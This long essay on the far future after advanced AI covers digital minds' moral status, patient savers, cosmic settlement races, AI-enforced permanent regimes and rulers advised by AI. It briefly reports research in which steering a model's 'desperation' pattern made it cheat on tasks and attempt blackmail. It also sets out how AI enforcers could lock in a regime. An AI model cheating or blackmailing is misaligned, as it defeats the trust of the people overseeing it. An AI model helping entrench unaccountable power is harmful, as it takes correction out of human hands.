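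Surveys show broad doubt about current AI systems and much less agreement about future ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports philosophers' views on current systems and AI researchers' expectations, while *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports philosophers' views on future systems. The newest figures come from a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers that is mostly about infants. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) gives the survey's results on AI.

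| Respondents | Current AI systems | Future AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, 2020 | 3% lean towards calling them conscious, 82% against | 39% lean towards, 27% against |
| AI researchers | 1% median probability that some had experiences by 2024 | 25% by 2034, 70% by 2100 |
| Caviola and Saad's respondents, 2025 | 4.5% median probability by 2025 | 50% by 2050 |
| Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's respondents, 2026 | 6% say some are conscious | 39% say some will be |

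The rows aren't directly comparable, because two of the surveys counted people and the other two asked each person for a probability. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers also gave respondents no "don't know" option. Theories of consciousness disagree as well. *AI and Consciousness* notes that integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a system affect one another, implies that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI denies that AI systems undergo any experiences.

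Wrongly denying that digital minds matter morally could do great harm, and so could wrongly assuming that they do. Carlsmith expects that in the long run almost all thinking will be digital, so if digital minds are moral patients, they will be almost all the moral patients there are. Even counting them is difficult, because a single widely used model may be many patients, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains. But people who credit empty machines with feelings could waste resources on them and make AI harder to control. They might even hand the future to AI citizens who experience nothing. Bradley and Saad (2025) say in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI developers must avoid both building systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Few people are working out how society should handle this, and *Digital minds governance*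 says its own field barely exists.

Settling the philosophy wouldn't guarantee good treatment anyway. Carlsmith points out that slaveholders knew that slaves were conscious and kept them all the same.

### Factory farms and side effects

Barnett thinks a mostly selfish future could resemble the present treatment of animals. There were no factory farms in 1900, and according to Forethought they now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. Hardly anyone wants the animals to suffer, but people want cheap meat, and they spend a little on animal welfare and far more on the industry that causes the suffering. Barnett thinks harm of this kind could outweigh whatever good the altruistic 10 per cent does.

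His critic in the 2024 exchange expects side effects like this to become less important. What a very rich person wants from a large boat does little good or harm compared with the best or worst uses of the money, so any serious harm must come from building it. Better technology should give people what they want with fewer by-products. For example, the cheapest way to make meat would probably not involve an animal, because an animal uses most of its feed to stay alive and move about.

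That is a good argument about meat, but it is less convincing about digital workers. A meat producer can save money by leaving out the brain, whereas the owner of a digital worker is paying for its thinking. If the cheapest systems that can do the work also happen to have experiences, cutting costs won't remove those experiences, and nothing guarantees that they will be pleasant.

Barnett considers it at least somewhat likely that the ability to suffer will make AI systems more productive or cheaper to train. Suppose that distressed workers produce 5 per cent more than contented ones. The man who wanted only a million of his trillion units for his own comfort could switch to contented workers and live just as well by using about 50,000 more units, which he would hardly notice. The monument-builder would have to give up about 5 per cent of his monuments, and he might not care enough about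 others to do that. So the risk of suffering is greatest with selfish wants that never fade, which are also the ones that leave nothing for strangers.

A little evidence suggests that distress makes AI workers behave worse. The Digital Minds Newsletter reports that Anthropic's researchers found 171 internal patterns resembling emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to cheat on its tasks and attempt blackmail, while strengthening the calm pattern had the opposite effect. An owner who wants reliable workers would therefore have a selfish reason to keep them calm. But the researchers don't claim that Claude feels anything, and they didn't test whether suffering could make training cheaper.

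Most of the harm may occur during training. Carlsmith once heard a well-known philosopher of mind say it was plausible that ordinary AI training involves pain. He roughly estimates that xAI used as much computation to train Grok 3 as a human brain performs in about 10,000 years. The median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey expected only 10 per cent of digital minds' welfare to arise before deployment, since companies run far more copies of a model than they train. A minority thought that most or all of the intense experiences might occur during training.

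### How much harm would outweigh the good

Suppose an owner has 100 units, spends 90 on himself and 10 well, and does one point of good with each of the 10. If each selfish unit does h points of harm to others, the total is

10 − 90h

This turns negative once h exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11. If a selfish unit does more than one-ninth as much harm as a well-spent unit does good, the selfish share does more harm than the rest does good. The threshold depends heavily on how much he keeps.

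| Share spent selfishly | Harm per selfish unit at which the total reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

How likely h is to be that high depends on what he spends the selfish units on. If he spends a ninth of them on running miserable workers, and a unit of misery is as bad as a well-spent unit is good, the total is zero. But a mind designed to be as happy as possible might be much happier than an overworked accounting system is unhappy. If a well-spent unit does ten times as much good as a unit spent on miserable workers does harm, the total stays positive even if he spends every selfish unit on such workers, with 10 points of good against 9 of harm.

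Christiano's view that deliberate effort is far more effective than accident therefore supports the critic here, provided that all of the 10 per cent goes to creating as much good as possible. If half of it went to university buildings that did nothing for anyone's welfare, the threshold would fall to about 0.06. Many people also think that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness. If it matters ten times as much, the advantage of deliberate effort disappears in this example, and one selfish unit in nine is again enough to cancel the good.

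An owner may also harm others deliberately for selfish reasons. A man who enjoys dominating people might want subjects who really fear him, and better technology would help him create them. The critic's argument about by-products doesn't apply to him, because he wants the fear itself.

### Whether an empty galaxy is a loss

The calculation so far has counted creating a happy being as a benefit. Some people don't accept this, and they would judge a selfish owner very differently.

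On the total view in population ethics, the best outcome is the one with the most welfare, so adding a happy life makes the world better, just as improving an existing life does. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 possible lives is about 5 × 10^47 for each of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. An owner who leaves one galaxy empty, or fills it with automation that feels nothing, therefore forgoes far more good lives than the number of people who have ever lived on Earth.

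On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Leaving a galaxy empty is therefore no loss, unless someone who already exists had a use for it. Forethought remarks that people who don't exist can't complain about their nonexistence. Defenders of the total view find this worrying because nobody will speak up for the missing lives, while defenders of the person-affecting view take it as a sign that there is nothing to complain about.

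Both views have consequences that many people find hard to accept. On the total view, it can be good to create an immense workforce whose lives are barely worth living. If 10^20 digital servants each had a thousandth of the welfare of a good human life, their lives would together be as good as 10^17 good human lives, and better than any smaller number of them.

The person-affecting view has trouble with choices about which minds to create. Suppose the owner can make workers who will be mildly content or, at the same cost, different workers who will be delighted with life. If he chooses the first design, the delighted workers never exist, and the mildly content ones can't say he made them worse off, since they wouldn't otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. He obviously should have made the happier workers, but a strict person-affecting view gives no reason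 why.

On a strict version of the view, it is also hard to explain why creating a miserable being is wrong, since that being would not otherwise have existed either. Most people who hold the view therefore add that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is neutral. This changes the calculation about the 90 units and the 10. If the 10 well-spent units go to creating happy new beings, they now add nothing to the total, so any suffering among the workers makes it negative. The owner could still do good by helping those who already exist, but that would use only a tiny part of what he has. Someone who holds this view would want him to leave the rest of his galaxies empty, which on the total view would be an enormous waste.

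## Patient savers and permanent regimes

An owner's values will shape the far future only if the owner, or someone who shares those values, still controls the resources when they are used. Christiano expects people who care about the far future to end up with most resources through competition. MacAskill thinks whoever holds power when advanced AI arrives, whether or not they are patient, may be able to keep their values in force indefinitely.

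### Why competition might favour patience

Christiano argued in 2013 that many people are wrong to expect competition to wear away kindness until only the ruthless are left. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to stay alive, build up a fortune and defend it as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, because both need resources. On Christiano's account, competition rewards patience, because people who care about what happens in a thousand years will save while people who care only about the next few decades will spend, and the savers will end up owning most resources.

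Suppose that all wealth earns 5 per cent a year. A patient group owns 1 per cent of it and consumes nothing, while everyone else consumes 4 per cent of their wealth each year. The patient group's wealth grows at 5 per cent and everyone else's at 1 per cent, so the ratio between them, which starts at 1 to 99, grows at 4 per cent. With continuous compounding, the two sides are equal after t years, where

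e^(0.04t) = 99

This gives t = ln(99)/0.04, or about 115 years.

| Years | Patient group's share of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 115 | 50% |
| 150 | 80% |
| 230 | 99% |

Starting with less wealth delays this surprisingly little. A group with one millionth of all wealth would need about 345 years to reach half. The difference in spending matters much more. If the group with 1 per cent consumed 3 per cent of its wealth a year instead of nothing, it would need 460 years.

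Christiano expects something similar in politics, where people who care about government a century from now will use their influence to shape it rather than to win today's disputes.

Christiano gives two reasons why patient people don't already own everything, as his argument would seem to predict. First, evolution gave animals appetites that happen to make them multiply, rather than making them work backwards from a distant goal. Second, people can't copy their values into their heirs. A man who builds up a fortune for a cause leaves it to children with their own ideas, or to a foundation whose staff gradually pull its aims back towards everyone else's. AI systems that kept their founder's goals would have neither weakness.

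What patient people want is a separate question. Christiano expected that once short-term wants drop out, the remaining wants will resemble the moral views people already profess. He guessed that if people with those views bargained successfully, the result might be ten times worse by his standards than a future built on his values alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that this impression came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

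### Patience without kindness

*Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) reconstructs Christiano's argument as three premises and disputes each. The premises are that people who care most about the future will have outsized influence over it, that their values are close to Christiano's, and that a future shaped by such people will be good.

Nazis, Maoists and religious fundamentalists have also cared strongly about the future. To show what this could do, Crawford borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory. If a group makes up a share x of the population and spreads at rate f, while the average rate is f̄, its share changes at the rate

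x(f − f̄)

In Crawford's example, 1 per cent of people are far-sighted and share Christiano's values, 0.2 per cent are fanatics, and the rest care only about the short term. Their growth rates are 1.5, 1.8 and 1 respectively. The group that shares Christiano's values rises to just over 20 per cent of the population after about eight steps, but by then the fanatics make up half. By the twentieth step, the first group is back to about 1 per cent. Without the fanatics, it would have reached 60 per cent in ten steps.

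Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage forever, but he doubts that well-meaning people would either. Impartial concern for others may appeal to more people in quiet times, but fanatics recruit well when people are frightened and are more willing to use new technology in drastic ways.

His rates describe recruitment, but Christiano's argument works best for accumulation, which doesn't require converting anyone. The result is milder for savers, because people who consume nothing all earn 5 per cent, whatever they are saving for. Their combined share of wealth grows at the expense of impatient people, but if fanatics start with a fifth as much as well-meaning savers, they will still have a fifth as much when the two groups together own 99 per cent of everything. Christiano's argument therefore depends on decent people holding most of the wealth that patient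 savers have today, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Selfish people can also be patient. Christiano expected people's wishes for their own lives to lose influence over time, which is plausible while everyone dies within a century. But an egoist who expects to live for a million years has a strong reason to save. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill's essay for Forethought, makes the same point about rulers, who would need no ideology to want to keep power if they could enjoy it indefinitely.

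If selfish wants level off, patience loses much of its advantage too. An owner who has run out of things to buy saves by default, as many billionaires already do. If everyone else consumed 0.5 per cent of their wealth a year instead of 4 per cent, the patient group would need about 920 years to catch up. So the case for optimism about a single owner depends on selfish people running out of uses for money, while the case for optimism about competition depends on them continuing to spend it.

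The return of 5 per cent is a further assumption. In an economy that needs workers, each extra machine has fewer people to operate it, so as savers accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that this has so far limited the inequality that saving creates, but probably will not once AI and robots can replace labour. Patel expects the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors to eventually control all the galaxies.

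Investors' sophistication may matter as much as their patience. Much of the wealth from AI is created in private companies, and when Trammell and Patel wrote, the Sultan of Oman could buy into xAI while an American with an ordinary retirement account could not. An investor who earns an extra 4 percentage points of return pulls ahead as fast as one who forgoes consuming 4 per cent of his wealth, even if the first investor cares nothing about the distant future.

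Savers must also hold on to what they save. A fund that faces a 1 per cent annual risk of confiscation, fraud or capture by its own trustees has less than a one-in-three chance of lasting 115 years.

### When speed beats saving

Saving benefits the saver only if other people respect the saver's property. Property rights may not exist in unsettled space, and the economist Robin Hanson worked out what might happen without them in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998).

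In his model, settlers land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Whoever arrives first gets the oasis, since it is hard to enforce a claim against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Settlers want different things, and each colony acts independently. Over many generations, the descendants of the settlers who advanced fastest come to occupy the frontier.

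Suppose that some settlers at the front could keep up and still increase their numbers. A few of them could use the surplus to travel faster, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until no surplus remains. If an oasis launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, then at the leading edge

N/A = 1

An oasis could spend all its resources launching a trillion seeds, and on average one would found a colony. Settlers who fall behind have inherited the same wants, so they hurry after the frontier instead of staying to build anything lasting.

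Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. In a steadily moving wave, his settlers have "infinite patience" for investments whose returns keep pace with it. But they invest only in expanding the frontier, so they never use the resources for anything else. Selection for patience, taken far enough, could favour people who never spend on what they were saving for.

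The waste may be smaller than this suggests. The leading settlers would leave behind resources that grow too slowly to interest them, and Hanson allows that slower waves of settlers with other preferences might follow and use what remains. Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range settlement, which takes few generations. If probes were launched straight from the Solar System to distant galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg imagined, competition would have little time to change anyone's values.

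A society that wanted happy lives could also race for galaxies as hard as everyone else, and wait to create those lives until no unclaimed galaxy remained within reach. If the extra instructions its probes had to carry slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Over an unlimited distance, even that handicap would eventually lose the society the race, but the reachable universe is finite.

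Hanson (2008) later wrote that the behaviour of our descendants on the frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. They might agree beforehand who gets which galaxies, or send out probes whose goals cannot drift. The second option seems to address most of the worry about waste, but a technology that keeps a probe's goals fixed for billions of years could also keep a government's goals fixed for that long.

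### How AI could hold a regime's values in place

The standard treatment of this possibility is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can. In the definition Forethought quotes from the paper, a feature of society becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was once really uncertain, but far fewer outcomes now have any serious chance. A locked-in feature can still change over time. For example, a society could be locked into an endless cycle of booms and slumps.

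Suppose a government already has no rival strong enough to overthrow it and wants its constitution to last forever. Forethought, following Finnveden and his co-authors, describes how the government might do this.

To make a regime permanent, its founders could start by training an AI system that understands the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. Founders of past regimes had to rely on written texts, which later judges and officials could interpret as they pleased.

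The government then gives this system power. The AI could run the country itself, or every police and military machine could obey the constitution, refer disputed cases to the central system, and hunt for anyone trying to build machines with other loyalties. Revolutions have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, but these machines would not refuse.

Next, the government stores copies of the system's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained network behaves, in many places. A computer can compare these copies and repair them, whereas parents pass on their values very imperfectly. Suppose each stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in a given year. If the government keeps three copies and corrects any digit on which one disagrees with the other two, an error survives only if two copies fail at the same digit in the same year. For any given digit,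 the chance of that is about three in a trillion, and more copies would make it smaller.

The AI systems in the police and the courts will keep learning, so their goals might drift. The government therefore occasionally reloads the original version and has it examine them. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

A ruler who would rather not trust a constitution might preserve himself instead. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training a close imitation of it. Copies of that mind, which would not age, could then have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army.

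The population need not be unhappy about this. Most new minds would probably be AI systems, and whoever designed them could choose their preferences. A ruler whose subjects were all designed to admire him would not need to spy on them. Values could also stop changing without a dictator, if AI designers and parents gave each new generation the prevailing moral opinions. Max Planck thought that science advances because old scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, people who design their successors could end it by accident.

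People might also make their own beliefs and values permanent. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and social pressure might push many others to make themselves permanently horrified by whatever their neighbours condemn.

Outsiders have ended many regimes. A world government would face no outsiders, and smaller powers could be just as safe if defending took far fewer resources than attacking. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but the distances between stars might give them a lasting one. Two powers could also make a treaty permanent by building it into the AI systems that run their armies. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once researchers had made nearly every possible discovery.

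### How small the risks would have to be

To last for a very long time, a regime needs an extremely low risk of collapse each year. A regime with a one-in-a-thousand risk each year will probably be gone within 700 years. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, the risk must average no more than about one in 1.4 billion a year, which is far lower than any human institution has achieved.

Forethought answers that the risk could keep falling, in a process it calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then uses those to secure the next forty, and so on. If each stage is twice as long as the one before and has a 95 per cent chance of success, the regime has about a 42 per cent chance of completing seventeen stages, which would take it past a million years. With a constant 5 per cent risk in every decade, its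 chance of lasting even a thousand years would be about 0.6 per cent.

So the regime's annual risk has to fall about as fast as its age rises. This is more plausible for dangers that a government can study and remove, such as floods, epidemics and plots, than for dangers nobody has thought of.

Forethought considers it reasonably likely that one dominant power or alliance will emerge in the decades after AGI, and more likely than not that AI will cause explosive technological and industrial growth. It cites 2025 forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how valuable the future turns out to be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI systems taking control.

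Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the standard deviation, which measures spread in the original units, is 10 points today, losing a third of the variance would reduce it to about 8.2. On this estimate, most of our uncertainty about the future's value would remain in 2100. This is a much weaker claim than a prediction that some regime will rule forever, but a third would still be an extraordinary amount for one century to decide.

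### Regimes that were meant to be permanent

The obvious objection is that people have tried to build permanent regimes many times. Nazi propagandists promised a thousand-year Reich, which lasted twelve years. Forethought lists several rulers who tried to eliminate every rival set of beliefs, and most of their regimes did not outlive them by long.

| Regime | What ended it | What an AI-run regime would rely on instead |
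|---|---|---|
| Mary I's Catholic England, 1553–58 | She died and a Protestant succeeded her | A ruler or constitution that does not die |
| Nazi Germany, 1933–45 | Foreign armies | No outside rival, or very strong defences |
| Soviet Union, 1922–91 | Its officials and republics stopped supporting it | Enforcers that do not defect |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia, 1975–79 | Vietnam invaded | No outside rival, or very strong defences |

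Advanced AI might remove each of the things that ended the regimes in the table, so the record is weaker evidence than it first appears. It covers only regimes whose rulers were mortal, whose soldiers could disobey and whose neighbours had armies. But the founders of these regimes also knew about death, mutiny and invasion and took precautions they thought adequate, and their regimes still ended. A forecaster who listed every known threat to the Soviet Union in 1935 would probably not have predicted how it ended.

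Destroying a set of values has been easier than preserving one. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. The Catholic Church still exists but has lost its hold over most of the continent. An AI-run regime might likewise prevent many futures permanently without being able to choose which of the others happens. That would still count as lock-in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*.

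Some values have lasted without being enforced by terror. Forethought suggests that America's founders may turn out to have locked in some of theirs, if the United States leads in AI and builds liberal principles into the institutions that follow. Those principles have survived for about 250 years, but in an altered form, which suggests that values may last better when later generations can revise them than when they are fixed.

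In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He described his earlier discussion of societies stable for billions of years as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. At the time, he could cite only some informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap on the engineering side, but there is still no evidence from experience, since nobody has yet observed an AI-run institution lasting even ten years.

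The scheme also needs an AI system that reliably does what its makers intended, and AI companies can't yet build one. If they get it slightly wrong, the regime will preserve the mistake as exactly as the rest. Copying a goal exactly also doesn't settle what it means in circumstances its makers never imagined. If a constitution protects "citizens", for example, the regime must eventually decide whether a million copies of one citizen get a million votes. The original system can rule on this, but its ruling will be new law.

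A ruler may not want an AI system that truly enforces his constitution, because it would hold him to it even after he changed his mind, and few dictators have liked being constrained. He might prefer a system that simply obeys him. His values could then change greatly over ten thousand years, but Forethought would still count this as persistent influence, since the outcome would depend on who he was at the start.

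These objections suggest that a regime is less likely to preserve one detailed set of values for billions of years than the step-by-step account implies. They are weaker against the broader claim that whoever holds power early could permanently narrow what is possible.

### If lock-in comes first

Patient savers increase their share of wealth slowly. In the example with 5 per cent returns, the patient group has 2.2 per cent of all wealth after 20 years and 4.8 per cent after 40. Forethought puts most of its probability for AGI's arrival within the next two decades or so, and expects many of the technologies that make lock-in possible to follow within years or decades.

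Faster economic growth wouldn't necessarily help patient people catch up. If AI raised returns from 5 to 50 per cent and everyone else still consumed 4 per cent of their wealth each year, the patient group's wealth would grow at 50 per cent and the others' at 46, so parity would still take 115 years. It would take less than 12 years only if the others kept consuming four fifths of their income, as they did before, which is unlikely after their income has risen tenfold.

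Space settlement could permanently fix how resources are divided, even without a dictator. Forethought points out that if star systems are easy to defend and go to whoever arrives first, the groups that are strongest then could keep them indefinitely. If a government auctioned them instead, the richest bidders would have the advantage.

However, an auction would suit patient people much better than a race. They would put everything they had into distant galaxies, which impatient people would hardly want. Suppose the patient group owns 2.2 per cent of all wealth and bids all of it, while everyone else bids 1 per cent of theirs. The patient group would then get about 69 per cent of the galaxies, or about 18 per cent if the others bid 10 per cent. Patient people can therefore gain a large share quickly where distant resources are for sale and the buyer's title is secure, but not under a ruler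 who keeps everything.

The people best placed to lock in their values early may be the wrong people to do so. Forethought observes that anyone convinced of his own values can think it reckless not to entrench them, because a rival might entrench something worse. Crawford argues that far-sighted, well-meaning people have stronger reasons to hold back, because they are more aware of how much is at stake and how easily they could be mistaken about the consequences and about morality. Someone who cares only about the next few years has no such reservations about reshaping institutions for his own benefit, and the effects may last just as long.

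In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson ranks the day when the dominant actors start to take a long view among the most important future dates, arguably as important as human extinction or the founding of a world government. He asks in what order such dates will come. The order is crucial for patient savers because if a regime permanently stops resources from changing hands while they own 2 per cent, they will never own more, however little they consume.

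## A ruler who asks AI advisers what is good

A ruler who makes his power permanent could still change the opinions he had when he took it. He could think for a few centuries with AI advisers who know more and reason better than any human, and the delay would put only a tiny fraction of galaxies out of his reach. If most rulers would end up with good values this way, it would matter much less who ruled. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and then bringing such a future about.

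### Why secure power might improve a ruler

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, has defended a version of this view in a debate with a pseudonymous opponent. He estimates that if one powerful person permanently controlled an obedient AI far more capable than any human, there would be a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good or very good outcome and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a very bad one. He would rather nobody built such an AI yet, and he defends a single ruler mainly because he thinks it would be more dangerous to give everyone an AI that can invent new weapons.

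Herd starts from the premise that most people wish others more good than ill. He points out that people usually look after their children and pets, and that most give strangers at least a little, though few give much. He thinks powerful people are only modestly worse than average, a claim that depends on what kind of person seizes power.

He also thinks past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance, and that few did it for pleasure. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, so kings did terrible things to stay in power. Russian nobles seem to have exploited their serfs most harshly when they themselves faced ruin. Under Khrushchev, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with secure power and truthful advisers would have none of these motives, would make few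 such mistakes, and could make his subjects richer than kings with a single order.

The next premise is that people's character depends on their circumstances. Herd expects people who feel safe to become kinder and to keep improving as long as they are safe. He thinks competing for power corrupts people, but that holding it securely "probably purifies" them.

Finally, the ruler has to keep listening. Herd expects few rulers to fix their values forever, because that would mean giving up their freedom. A ruler will hear critics call him a tyrant and will probably ask his AI whether they have a point. He could order it to flatter him, but he would remember giving the order, whereas people who deceive themselves in the ordinary way don't notice they are doing it.

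Herd expects that after centuries of this, most people would arrive at "roughly libertarian utilitarianism". They would want other beings to be free and happy, but keep a large share of resources for their own projects. He presents this as a prediction about human motives, so it doesn't depend on moral facts existing.

The evidence for this is thin. Herd says psychology indirectly supports his account of character, but nobody has ever held the kind of power he describes. He admits that his knowledge of Russian serfdom comes from asking AI models. His impression that happy people almost never abuse those in their power may be right, but kindness could be making them happy, in which case making a cruel man happy might not make him kinder.

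### Leopold II and the yes-men

Herd's opponent cites Leopold II of Belgium, who treated the Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly. One man's character can't explain the difference, so the opponent attributes it to his power, which was far less accountable in the Congo. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with AI workers would need nobody's labour. The opponent's other example is the early United States, which didn't need Native Americans' labour and treated them terribly anyway. But the settlers wanted land, and a ruler who owned billions of galaxies would already have plenty. In both cases the powerful side stood to gain from the cruelty, so neither shows how a ruler would behave with power but nothing to gain.

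The opponent also worries that a ruler who can easily spare resources for his favourite creatures might not choose existing humans, since he could design creatures he liked better. This worry doesn't depend on history.

The premise that the ruler would listen seems weaker to me than the one about motives. Rulers have often preferred yes-men, and a sole ruler would have no equals to argue with. One reader of the debate adds that comfort tends to make people complacent. People often try to improve themselves only after distractions stop working, and advanced AI could supply an endless stream of better ones. In the reader's example, few people would expect a three-year-old to grow into the best version of himself if he got whatever he asked for and never met a difficulty he didn't request.

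That reader takes Herd to be assuming that the ruler has some small chance each day of asking for help in becoming wiser, so that in a long enough life he is bound to ask. But he might first make a request that rules it out, such as asking the AI to take away his doubts. Suppose the chance of the wise request is one in 10,000 each day and the chance of the foolish one is one in 1,000. The probability that the wise request comes first is

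0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001) ≈ 9%

Living longer doesn't raise this figure, since only the ratio of the two chances matters.

Herd replied that the ruler doesn't have to improve at all. If he cares even slightly more about people's welfare than about making them suffer, he can tell the AI to make their lives better. This claim is safer than the one about purification, and it may well be true of people who are already alive, because keeping them comfortable would take almost none of his resources. But in deciding what to do with the remaining galaxies, he would have to weigh a slight concern for others against whichever of his other wants fades most slowly.

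### Wanting good things and wanting whatever is good

Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she could do. If she would keep helping them even after learning that something else was better, philosophers would say she wants the good *de re*, meaning she wants a particular thing that she takes to be good. If she would switch, she wants the good *de dicto*, meaning she wants whatever turns out to be good. Forethought makes this distinction because only wanting the good *de dicto* would lead a ruler to ask what is good and then act on an answer he dislikes.

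Few people seem to have much desire to do whatever they would judge good after long reflection. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. You might strongly suspect that after countless years of honest reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, and would spend the money differently. Most people would still buy the present. A ruler might feel the same way about his nation or church, and not identify with a wiser self who had stopped caring about it.

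Other people do want advice, but only within limits. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. A ruler could likewise tell his AI to take a scripture as true, or to count only the interests of biological humans. The AI might then give honest and brilliant advice without ever questioning the assumption that did the most damage.

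The AI could try explaining to the ruler why he should change his mind. Forethought compares this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An argument that would persuade the ruler after a million years of study, with a much better brain, may not persuade him now. He could accept the conclusion his wiser self would reach without understanding the argument, but only if he already wanted to defer to that self.

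### Why present agreement may not last

People with very different moral outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought argues that this doesn't mean they are close to agreeing on everything, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has them, people must decide what to use them for, and a life designed for the most pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. The life designed for pleasure might become uniform bliss, with hardly any preferences.

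Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler whom nobody can pressure would have no such reason to adopt his neighbours' morals.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so moral views that are close now may diverge with more of it. Forethought compares this to two people walking from the same spot, who must still be close together after ten metres but may not be after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, they are 1.7 metres apart after ten metres and about 17 miles apart after a hundred miles.

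This assumes that nothing draws them together. Moral reflection might lead people who start with different views to the same conclusions, and the spread of democracy and the abolition of slavery might be signs of this. Forethought is cautious about this evidence, because people brought up with modern values will tend to think that history has been moving towards better ones. Liberal values may also have spread because they made industrial economies richer, and that advantage could disappear once human labour has no economic value.

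### If there are moral facts, and if there are none

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If so, very capable advisers might discover which claims are true, and Forethought considers convergence more likely. But the truth could be so strange that the ruler wouldn't want to act on it. For example, it might require him to replace everyone he loves with minds he finds repellent.

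Whether a ruler would act on his advisers' moral conclusions depends partly on how moral belief is connected to motivation. Internalists think anyone who believes an act is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to it. A ruler who expected the answer to affect him this way might avoid asking, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think a person can believe an act is wrong and not care. If they are right, the ruler could accept his advisers' conclusion and ignore it, as many people agree they should give more to charity and don't.

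If moral realism is false, the ruler's conclusions will depend on his starting point and on how he reflects. Forethought calls the choices that remain open "free parameters". Two rulers who both become classical utilitarians could still disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that nobody has ever had. They may also reflect differently, with one trusting his intuitions about particular cases and the other giving them up for a simpler theory.

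Suppose there are 20 such questions and the rulers have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all of them is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. With 50 questions it is about half of one per cent. These figures assume that the questions are independent, and are too low if the rulers agree for a reason that applies to all of them.

The value lost through their disagreements depends on how the answers combine. If each question accounts for an equal part of the value, a ruler who gets a tenth of them wrong by the other's standards loses a tenth of the value. But some mistakes could eliminate all of it. If one ruler fills his galaxies with machines that he wrongly believes to be conscious, getting the other 19 questions right doesn't help. Forethought assumes that the best futures are a narrow target. Anyone who thinks the value from each answer mostly adds up has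 less reason to worry about divergence.

The realist half of the dilemma is less convincing. By the satiation argument, a slight wish to do whatever is right might be enough to make the ruler follow the advice. He could keep a galaxy for the people he loves and give the rest to the cause his advisers told him was right, even if he found it bizarre. So if there are moral facts, advice from AI might do a great deal of good, though Forethought is right that nobody can count on it.

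### Which wiser self to ask

A ruler who doesn't believe in moral facts might still hope to be corrected by a better version of himself. According to idealising subjectivism, a person should value whatever an idealised version of him would value. Carlsmith (2021) had treated this view as his best guess about the nature of morality, but in *On the limits of idealized values* he describes three problems with it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

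All three would trouble a ruler who asked his advisers what he would want if he were wiser. They would have to ask what he meant by wiser, because he could read all of philosophy, live a thousand different lives or meditate for a century, and each might leave him with different values. If he chose the method whose results he expected to like, he would be using his present values to select the standard meant to correct them. If he simply waited for the answer, he would be treating it as a discovery when it is partly his own decision.

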